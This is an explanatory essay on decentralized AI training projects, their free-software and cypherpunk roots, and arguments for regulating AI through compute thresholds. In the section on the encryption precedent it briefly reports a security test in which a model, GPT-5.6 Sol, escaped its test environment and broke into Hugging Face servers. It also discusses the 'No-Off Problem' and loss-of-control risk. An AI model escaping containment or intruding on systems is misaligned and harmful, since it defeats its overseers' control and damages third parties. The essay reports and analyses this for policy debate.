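# The decentralized AI movement and its case against centralized control of compute

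## What decentralized AI is and who is building it

Decentralized AI loosely refers to projects that build or run AI on hardware belonging to many separate owners, so that no one company or government can decide who takes part. Some of these projects rent out spare chips. Others answer users' questions on strangers' machines, and the most ambitious train large language models over ordinary internet connections. In October 2026 Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen mapped the field for the Decentralization Research Center, drawing on thirty-six interviews. They found working alternatives to the big companies in every area except chip manufacturing and training at the scale of the most capable models. Training is also the most politically charged area, because a group that can train its own model doesn't need anyone's permission to have one.

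### What a training run needs

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a developer feeds it text in small fragments, or tokens, and has it predict each next token. After each batch of text, the computers calculate which way and how far to adjust each parameter to improve the predictions a little. This list of corrections is the gradient. The computers apply it and repeat the process with the next batch, for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. The processing power for this, or compute, comes mostly from graphics processors (GPUs), and engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

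A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, and training it on one GPU would take far too long. Developers therefore split the work across many GPUs. They give each GPU a copy of the model and a share of the text, divide the model into pieces, or do both. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Agora* (2026), a technical report from the startup Pluralis by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues.

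When each GPU trains its own copy of a model, the GPUs must pool their gradients after every batch, and a gradient is about as large as the model. Datacenter links carry tens of gigabytes a second between machines and hundreds within one machine, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. The research group Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange over such a home connection would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Breakdowns add further delays, because in ordinary training every machine waits for the slowest and one failure stops them all. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta owned the cluster and could replace broken parts. A run on volunteers' computers also has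 to cope with people switching them off without warning.

Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others the net change in its parameters. The sites average these changes and resume training from the same updated model. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. Developers cut it further by sending only the largest changes, at lower numerical precision. However, the model learns less from the same compute, and this loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is comparable to losing a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as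 a centralized run.

### Distributed, decentralized and open

People in the field often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) ask policymakers to distinguish the two, and they classify training runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many places house it. Training is centralized when one party trains in one place, as xAI did with Grok 3. It is distributed when one party uses several distant sites, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralized training uses compute from many parties in many places, as with INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the startup Prime Intellect. For the fourth combination, many parties' compute in one place, the paper has only a question mark.

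Big companies spread training runs across sites because they cannot easily get enough electricity in one place. The largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. The decentralized projects instead want to build what Kryś and colleagues describe as a counterweight to those companies, through open models that a community owns together.

Kryś and colleagues' definition of decentralized training also requires that no central entity coordinate the run, a condition that their own example, INTELLECT-1, fits poorly. Prime Intellect organized that run and accepted only contributors it had approved, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the report on a rival run. Kryś and colleagues note that a network can remain centralized because all updates pass through one server or because an organization assigns the work and monitors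 the machines. They conceded in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. In practice, the term "decentralized" indicates who owns the hardware more reliably than who controls the training.

Both centralized and decentralized training can produce an open model. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Meta trained Llama 3 in its own datacenters and then published the weights. Pluralis is aiming for the reverse, a model trained by many participants whose weights are not open. On its *ICML Workshop* page, Pluralis says that in its approach, called Protocol Learning, "no single participant has, or can ever obtain, a full copy of the model". *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a further proposal from its researchers, is about training and using a model collectively without the complete weights ever existing in one place. The purpose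 is commercial as much as technical, because the people who trained the model can charge for its use if nobody can take a copy.

### The companies

Two motives recur among the founders. The practical one is to use the vast number of GPUs sitting idle around the world, according to Galaxy Research, which covers the crypto industry for investors. The other is political. Fortune (2025) reported that founders whose technology rests on decentralization consider it a problem that a few corporations could hold so much power.

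When Prime Intellect launched in April 2024, it promised that anyone would be able to contribute "compute, capital and code" to open models and share in owning them (Prime Intellect, 2024). Its founders wrote that power over the future of AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". The company trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on GPUs on several continents. INTELLECT-2 followed in 2025 and used reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and a program rewards the good ones. This stage suits scattered machines because most of the work is producing attempts, which requires little communication between machines. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the INTELLECT-2 run.

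INTELLECT-3, a later Prime Intellect model, often appears in lists of decentralized models but does not belong there. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. According to the model card, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the company started from an existing model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. It did the further training on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs in what Epoch AI calls "a centralized setting". By July 2026 the company had also changed how it described itself. In *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, Prime Intellect offers businesses the tools to train their own models and speaks of building "superintelligence in the open", but does not mention decentralized training.

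Nous Research argues in *Democratizing AI* that concentration nearly guarantees that AI systems will follow "a closed entity's vision" of alignment (making an AI behave as intended), while enormous computing power sits idle. Its answer is Psyche, a network that coordinates training through Solana, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no one owner can rewrite it. Nous presents Psyche as open to anyone, but Lidin and colleagues report that the organizers admitted only whitelisted participants to the run for Consilience, the 40-billion-parameter model that Nous began training on the network.

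Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, told Fortune that most decentralized AI projects require every computer to hold the whole model, which limits the model's size to what the smaller machines can store. Pluralis instead splits the model into consecutive stages. Each machine holds one stage, runs its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next stage. Compression reduces the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. In September 2025, Pluralis tried this on Node0, a 7.5-billion-parameter model, using more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs.

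Its better-documented run is Pluralis-8B, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Anyone could apply if they had a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system RAM and a 200-megabit connection. Avraham and colleagues count 612 separate applicants, of whom 208 got in. In all, 330 contributor nodes took part, about 60 at a time. The network got 63% as much training out of each unit of compute as a centralized cluster of H100s. The model's final error was slightly higher than that of a centralized run that used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any quality lost to compression.

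Supporters have described this run as larger than the report does. In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Jake Brukhman of CoinFund, an investor in Pluralis, wrote of "thousands" of GPUs, but the run used 330 nodes in total and 60 on a typical day. Pluralis held every piece of the model, because it ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and kept four nodes in each of the five stages between. It also operated the server that controlled who could join.

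Gensyn, a London company founded in 2020, works on how to pay strangers for machine-learning work and check that they did it. Its RL Swarm software lets people take part in joint reinforcement learning with their own machines. People from both Gensyn and Nous Research were among the first investors in Prime Intellect.

### The token networks

Bittensor came out of cryptocurrency and pays its contributors in TAO, a token they can trade. The network consists of many subnets, each a small market for one kind of AI work. In each subnet, "miners" do the task, "validators" score them, and the network pays both. Subnet 3, called Templar, specialized in training language models from scratch. The team behind it, Covenant AI, used it to train Covenant-72B and has since broken with Bittensor.

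Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. In each round, contributors trained alone for 20 minutes, then compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds. Contributors did not need approval to join, so a validator guarded against useless or hostile updates by measuring whether the model predicted sample text better or worse after each one. A contributor's standing depended on the result. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with no more than 20 in any one round.

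Anyone could join without approval, but the organizers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, the equivalent of a datacenter server and well beyond a hobbyist's means. Lidin and colleagues compare the model with two centrally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for a model named K2. It was slightly behind on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result puts decentralized training level with what one company could do about three years earlier, though the decentralized model used about half as much training text. The team hopes that "open participation, rather than centralized access to tightly coupled infrastructure" becomes the normal way to train large models.

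Other experiments continue on Bittensor. One that began in June 2026 joined 128 separately owned machines to train a 3-billion-parameter model, according to *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* on the community site TAO Daily.

0G Labs, a rival crypto company, disputes Covenant's record. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained DiLoCoX-107B, a model with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025, using technology it had developed with the telephone operator China Mobile. The company stresses the model's size and the ordinary one-gigabit links between the nodes. By the test of Kryś and colleagues, whether a run is decentralized depends on whether independent parties owned the nodes, not on model size or connection speed. A single company can also link its own sites over one-gigabit lines.

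### The collectives

Volunteer projects came before the startups. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group that wanted to build an open reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-3, and in 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model with public weights. Also in 2022, BigScience, a research workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face, gathered more than a thousand researchers to build BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model. Both projects decentralized who did the work, but the hardware remained centralized, with EleutherAI training on machines from the cloud company CoreWeave and BigScience on a French public supercomputer.

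Hivemind is an open-source library for training models on machines that strangers contribute over the internet. It grew out of Learning@home, a 2020 proposal by Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a 2021 run in which volunteers on consumer hardware finished in 22 days a job that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server more than three months. The organizers vetted the participants and assumed that their calculations were honest. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) lists Hivemind and Petals, a system for running large models on volunteers' machines, among the projects that showed mixed hardware on the internet could do this work.

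The companies have drawn heavily on these volunteers' work. Ryabinin co-authored the INTELLECT-1 report, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* credits his 2023 method, SWARM, as the basis for how the company's network passes work between machines.

### The main runs so far

The table lists only pretraining runs, which build a model from scratch. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience come from the Covenant-72B report, and the rest come from each run's organizers.

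| Run | Date | Parameters | Contributors | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | late 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes at once, with 112 H100 GPUs | Whitelisted entry; public weights |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | Whitelisted participants on the Psyche network | Whitelisted entry; public checkpoint |
| DiLoCoX-107B (0G Labs) | July 2025 | 107 billion | Nodes on one-gigabit links | Weights promised for a retrained version |
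| Node0 (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | Open entry; each node holds one piece |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | report of March 2026 | 72 billion | At least 70 participants, at most 20 per round | Open entry; public weights, Apache licence |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes, about 60 at once | Open entry above a hardware minimum; each node holds one piece |
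| Pluralis-13B (Pluralis) | September 2026 | 13 billion | Home GPUs and rented cloud machines | Open entry; each node holds one piece |

Parameter counts overstate the scale of some of these runs. Pluralis-13B processed 62.4 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as the smaller Pluralis-8B, because Pluralis meant it as a test of new software. Covenant-72B is the largest run in the table that demonstrably drew on independent owners and admitted them without a whitelist. It is still small by industry standards. At the end of 2025, while Covenant AI was still training it, Epoch AI estimated that the largest finished decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4.

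## Roots in free software, cypherpunk and crypto-anarchist thought

Many people in decentralized AI see their work as continuing older campaigns over software, encryption and money. Erik Voorhees, for example, invested early in Prime Intellect and launched Venice, an AI app built on a model from Nous Research. Axios (2024) called him "a cypherpunk from way back" and reported that Venice promised not to store users' questions. In an interview with Chris (2025) for Bitcourier, Voorhees placed Venice in a long history that begins with the separation of church and state. He said the cypherpunks, a group of programmers and privacy campaigners, fought in the 1990s to separate language from the state through encryption, and Bitcoin's pioneers then tried to do the same for money.

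These campaigns had different aims, and the AI projects that claim descent from them have inherited the differences.

### Free software and the right to modify

When Richard Stallman joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in 1971, its programmers routinely shared their code. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman compares this to cooks sharing recipes. By the early 1980s, many companies were selling programs without the source code, the human-readable text that programmers need in order to change them. Stallman decided to write a complete operating system, GNU, that everyone could share. In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985), he appealed for programmers, money and machines, and promised that anyone could modify GNU and pass it on, and that no distributor could stop others from doing the same.

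The movement later defined a free program by four freedoms, which Stallman (2002) sets out in *Free Software, Free Society*. Users may run the program for any purpose, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on their changed versions. "Free" refers to these rights, not the price, so anyone may charge for a copy. GNU's licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to grant recipients the same freedoms. Linux, the best-known program under this licence, now runs much of the internet.

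AI projects often cite Linux. Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, written before the 2024 US election, credits Linux developers with fixing security flaws more than 50% faster than private companies do. Nous concludes from this that AI would also be safer if many people could inspect it.

A model with open weights offers much of what Stallman wanted. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that users of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, can modify the model's parameters as well as run them. But the parameters are not source code. Users can adjust them through further training, but cannot see why they have the values they do or rebuild the model without the original data and a great deal of compute. In the online discussion *Opensource AI Must Win*, one commenter called downloadable models "opaque blobs" and said relying on them deepens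 people's dependence on the corporations that train them. Another replied that some publicly funded projects also release their data and methods, but conceded that their models are not on the same level.

The best free-software argument for decentralized training is that if only a few companies can afford to make models, everyone else's right to modify them depends on those companies continuing to publish them. People who could train models together would not need to wait for a release.

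### Cypherpunks and systems that no state can switch off

Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, was more interested in escaping governments than in sharing code. He wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) in 1988 and read it aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992. In it, he predicted that encryption would let people trade and make contracts without learning each other's legal identity, and that reputation would matter far more in their dealings than credit ratings did at the time. He expected governments to resist, citing national security, drug dealing and tax evasion. He conceded that many of these worries would be valid but did not think the resistance would succeed. In a 1993 message to another mailing list, May wrote that strong cryptography would make state power decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly".

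The manifesto's style was partly a joke. In the *Cyphernomicon*, a long document he compiled for the group, May recalled writing the manifesto quickly and deliberately mimicking the *Communist Manifesto*.

Eric Hughes, who founded the group with May and John Gilmore, had a milder aim. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself, and argued that people who wanted it would have to write the software themselves. He noted that a law against cryptography reaches only as far as a nation's borders, and added that software can't be destroyed and that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down".

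The idea that decentralized AI projects have taken up most is Hughes's claim that a widely dispersed system can't be shut down. Hughes meant this as reassurance, but its implications change considerably when the system is a powerful model. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis treats the same property as a danger. He uses "No-Off Problem" to mean that no one party can halt a model that a network has trained together. He still argues that decentralization reduces risk overall.

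### Bitcoin and payment without a trusted party

The cypherpunks wanted electronic money, but a digital coin is only data, so its owner could send the same coin to two people. Banks prevent this by keeping a record of who has paid whom. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) proposed keeping the record on what became the first blockchain. Some of the computers that maintain it, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the record and receives new coins. To rewrite the record, an attacker would have to redo this work faster than everyone else, which in practice takes more than half of the network's computing power.

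Nakamoto's protocol pays strangers to contribute hardware, which is the important part of its design for AI. Stallman's and Hughes's colleagues had given their labour away. Long offers Bitcoin as proof of how much hardware such payments can attract. By his calculation, the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, while Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022.

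Long compares electricity use because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic and so has no FLOP count. Mining also differs from training in ways that weaken his argument. Each miner works on the puzzle alone, and everyone else can check the answer almost instantly. Machines training a model must keep exchanging large updates, and Long calls checking their work a core problem. Bitcoin is good evidence that payment can gather machines and electricity, but not that those machines could train a model together.

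Bittensor also borrows from Bitcoin's security model. In *Bittensor*, the network's founding paper, Rao proposes that AI systems rate one another and receive tokens according to the ratings. He acknowledges that the ledger records the ratings but cannot audit the models, so a group could vote for itself. His remedy is to pay much more to participants trusted by the holders of most of the network's tokens, and he cites Bitcoin's similar assumption that no attacker has a majority. But Bittensor's participants judge one another's usefulness, which is much easier to dispute than the arithmetic Bitcoin's computers check.

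Bittensor's supporters openly present it as following Bitcoin's example. A 2026 Paris Blockchain Week speaker biography of its co-founder Jacob Steeves describes the network as using Bitcoin's approach to make AI "hard to coerce". *5 Lessons from Const on Campus*, in the Bittensor community newsletter TAO Times, describes Bitcoin as an escape from state-issued money and Bittensor as a bet that AI can escape the big labs in the same way.

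### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

The episode AI decentralists cite most often is the cypherpunks' fight with the US government over encryption. During the Cold War the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Cindy Cohn, a lawyer in the dispute, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that it was on the US Munitions List along with tanks and submarines, so exporting it required a licence. Few people outside government minded until they began to use the internet.

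In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages. Copies soon spread abroad, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that lasted three years, according to Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime*. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then his supporters had published the source code as a printed book, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the export of books, and readers abroad could scan the pages to reconstruct the program.

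Companies had the same trouble keeping encryption inside the country. Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 40-bit keys for export and one with 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values. But the browser was a free download, and according to a book from Packt, Netscape could not really restrict the stronger version to the United States.

The government also tried to build its own access into hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials held copies of the keys for investigations. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could make the chip encrypt a call without giving officials a working key. Manufacturers did not have to use Clipper, few customers wanted it, and the government abandoned the plan.

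*Bernstein v. United States* began when Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and learned that he would need an arms-export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, so a licence requirement restrained speech, but they stressed that they were not ruling on all software. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, though another federal appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

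People who welcomed the end of export controls on encryption disagree about what it achieved. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argued in a keynote published by Signal that companies then built vast surveillance businesses on the newly secure internet. Bernstein objected on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that a company like Amazon may have grown simply because customers liked shopping there. Even on his account, ending the controls did nothing to prevent the concentration of power in a few technology companies, which is what AI decentralists most want to avoid.

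### How well the precedent fits

In its July 2026 newsletter *America Should Out-Open China*, Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency, calls open AI, encryption and cryptocurrency "fronts in the same fight" over whether lawful technology can exist without a point of government access. It argues that Clipper would have weakened only law-abiding people, because criminals and hostile states were never going to use it. Coin Center cites as a recent parallel a security test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack code, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

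This is a good argument for letting defenders have open models. It has little bearing on decentralized training, because a single company trained GLM 5.2.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cites Clipper in opposing controls built into the chips. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that any built-in way to disable a GPU remotely would be a vulnerability for hackers to find. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the post appeared as Congress considered the Chip Security Act, which would require technology for tracking chips across borders and leave room for kill switches later. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in unrestricted sales, but the comparison is close, since Clipper and a GPU kill switch both put a hidden control into hardware that many people depend on. The comparison doesn't extend to rules that require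 a company to report or license a large training run, because those rules need no secret access.

In an essay, Nous Research repeats the old slogan that "information wants to be free" and asks what the world would be like if people needed "licenses to do math". The slogan fit encryption software because once someone had published PGP, anyone could copy it for free and run it on an ordinary computer. Export officers were trying to stop people from sending a file. A large training run also needs electricity, money and thousands of GPUs working for weeks, and few companies can make those chips. Publishing the training method doesn't supply these resources, which helps explain why the largest decentralized runs remain so far behind those of the big labs.

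The US government controls AI hardware at several points in the supply chain. Freethink's *Governing AGI* lists a ban on exporting high-performance GPUs to China in October 2022, followed by restrictions on chip-making equipment and, in December 2024, on specialized memory. A 2026 Lawfare article argued that the restrictions had not opened a lasting gap between the United States and China, and that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. But the developers of those models are companies and labs with substantial computing clusters. Their success shows that a determined industry can work around chip controls, but it is much weaker evidence that volunteers could.

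Published weights are much closer to PGP. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have required licences to export advanced chips and some model weights to most of the world. The encryption precedent is a strong argument against controlling weights, at least those that are already public, because anyone can copy the file and no government can recall it. The legal precedent is less certain, because the court in *Junger* protected source code on the grounds that programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of parameters that way.

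Investors draw a different analogy. Bitcoin Magazine's *AI's Bitcoin Moment* reports on a newsletter by Ben Lilly of Brownstone Research, who predicts that governments will try to ban open models and fail. He compares investing in decentralized AI now to buying Bitcoin in 2014. His evidence includes a senator's call for a ban and the alleged pressure on banks to drop crypto companies. However, the United States never banned Bitcoin, so its survival there doesn't show whether a ban would have worked.

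Coin Center also reports an objection from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center replies that the internet also needed enormous investment in cables and datacenters, and still ran on open protocols. That is a reasonable case for open models, but large companies owned most of the cables and datacenters. In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini draws a similar lesson from his own failed attempt at decentralization, the digital currency Libra. He thinks open networks do win eventually, but in unexpected forms, and notes that Linux never won on the desktop and "had to wait for the cloud".

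### Free copies and paid ownership

Not everyone who favours decentralization wants tokens. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group, defends open-source AI and decentralization as protection against oligarchs controlling everything. For many decentralized AI projects, though, decentralization means that contributors own a share of the model. Chakra's *The Third Epoch of AI* (2025) opens with the heading "From Model Access to Model Ownership", and utopai promises AI "owned by its users" in *Cypherpunk AI*.

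In its 2024 launch announcement, Prime Intellect said it wanted to build language models "like open-source software", so that anyone could improve on earlier work. It also planned a protocol for collective ownership, with "programmable licenses" to fund the models. These aims are in tension. Stallman accepts the sale of software but objects to an owner who can stop users from copying or changing it, and a licence that collects payment each time someone uses a model requires such an owner.

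Long resolves the conflict by giving up free copying. He argues that nobody can keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that people will contribute compute only if their share in a model is worth something. A datacenter with a copy could run the model more cheaply than the network, so Pluralis wants to make the weights impossible to extract.

The cypherpunks expected cryptography to weaken control over intellectual property. May's manifesto closes by likening cryptography to clippers that would cut the barbed wire around intellectual property. Hughes wrote that the cypherpunks' code was free for everyone in the world to use. Long, by contrast, expects to use cryptography to keep a model inside its network.

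Supporters of ownership have a serious point about who pays for training. MetaTrader's *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* calls free models "wonderful for users and ruinous for whoever pays the training bill", and presents tokenized weights as a way for decentralized AI to fund itself. Stallman faced a smaller version of this problem in the GNU Manifesto, when he explained how programmers would earn a living without owning their programs. He suggested teaching, support and custom work, and for larger projects a tax on computer sales that a public agency would spend on software development. May, however, expected cryptography to undermine the state's power to tax.

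## The case for regulating AI through compute

Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, limiting or licensing the chips and training runs behind it. Its supporters accept that, as the encryption dispute showed, no government can recall a file once people have copied it. They conclude that governments should act earlier, while a model is still in training and its developer depends on thousands of expensive machines.

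*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Sastry and Heim's coauthors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several people who then worked at OpenAI, one of the big labs that decentralists want to escape. The group recommends no particular policy and disagrees about which ones would be desirable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

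### What advocates want to prevent

Some of the harms that advocates fear would come from people misusing AI. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone design a new pathogen. The design could spread widely even if the model ran only once, on a few chips. Ordinary regulation, which restricts harmful uses of a product or makes the manufacturer pay afterwards, would do little here because regulators can't find every copy of a model, thieves can steal weights that a company never published, and nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

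Scher and colleagues worry most about losing control of the AI itself. A model's goals come from training, not from rules its developers write, and nobody can yet identify them by inspecting its billions of parameters. A system much more capable than its makers might pursue goals incompatible with human survival. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. These estimates are opinions about an unprecedented event, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance far exceeds the risk governments accept from, for example, nuclear power.

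Competition makes both dangers harder to manage, because a developer who slows down may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Rivals would therefore have to stop together, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

### Four properties of compute

Besides compute, a model needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few firms supply it. Compute also matters because more of it has reliably produced better models. Companies kept paying for more for that reason, and the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010.

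Large clusters are detectable because they use a lot of power and space. Amazon announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find datacenters about half that size. Satellite pictures do not show what the computers inside are doing, so regulators would also need reports from the owners.

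Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. The US government could not do this with the RSA encryption algorithm, which it tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s, because anyone can copy an algorithm.

Chips also have known speeds, so a regulator can calculate how much computation a given number of them could do, whereas nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

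The chip supply chain gives governments a few places to intervene. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for datacenters made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. Governments could therefore control AI chips without restricting phones or laptops. Decentralists argue that the same properties would make control over compute easy to abuse.

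### How a threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but nobody can predict this confidently before training. A developer can estimate the compute in advance, usually with this formula:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backward through the model to calculate the corrections, which takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

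The European Commission has published its own examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is just below 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which the Commission counts a model that can generate language as general-purpose and its provider takes on basic duties, such as having a copyright policy.

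Training Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula. By EU standards it is a general-purpose model, but its training used only about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward the regulatory threshold. Developers may estimate the total from the model's design or from the GPUs they used, if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must include compute used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and for generating private synthetic data, even if they discarded the data. They may leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. If a developer makes a model by averaging several sets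 of weights, the compute behind all of them counts. Low-communication training works by such averaging, so a decentralized project could not legally stay under the threshold by counting each contributor separately.

### The lines in law and in the proposed treaty

| Rule | Line | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
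| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the Commission, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Training is illegal | Proposal |

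President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second if fast links joined its chips within one datacenter. For models trained on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26, because such models might help people design weapons. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, which put the general threshold well beyond the reach of any hobbyist, university lab or startup. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold and places its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

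The EU presumes that any model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can accept or reject that argument. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

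When several parties develop a model together, as in a decentralized project, the EU AI Act usually places the legal duties on the group's coordinator, and sometimes on the group itself, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The Act also exempts some open models from part of the basic duties, but only if their weights are public. A model built on Pluralis's plan would not qualify, because nobody could extract its weights.

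The treaty would affect the movement far more than any existing law. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Covenant-72B's training run falls within this range, but its 70 or more participants did not share a facility that inspectors could visit.

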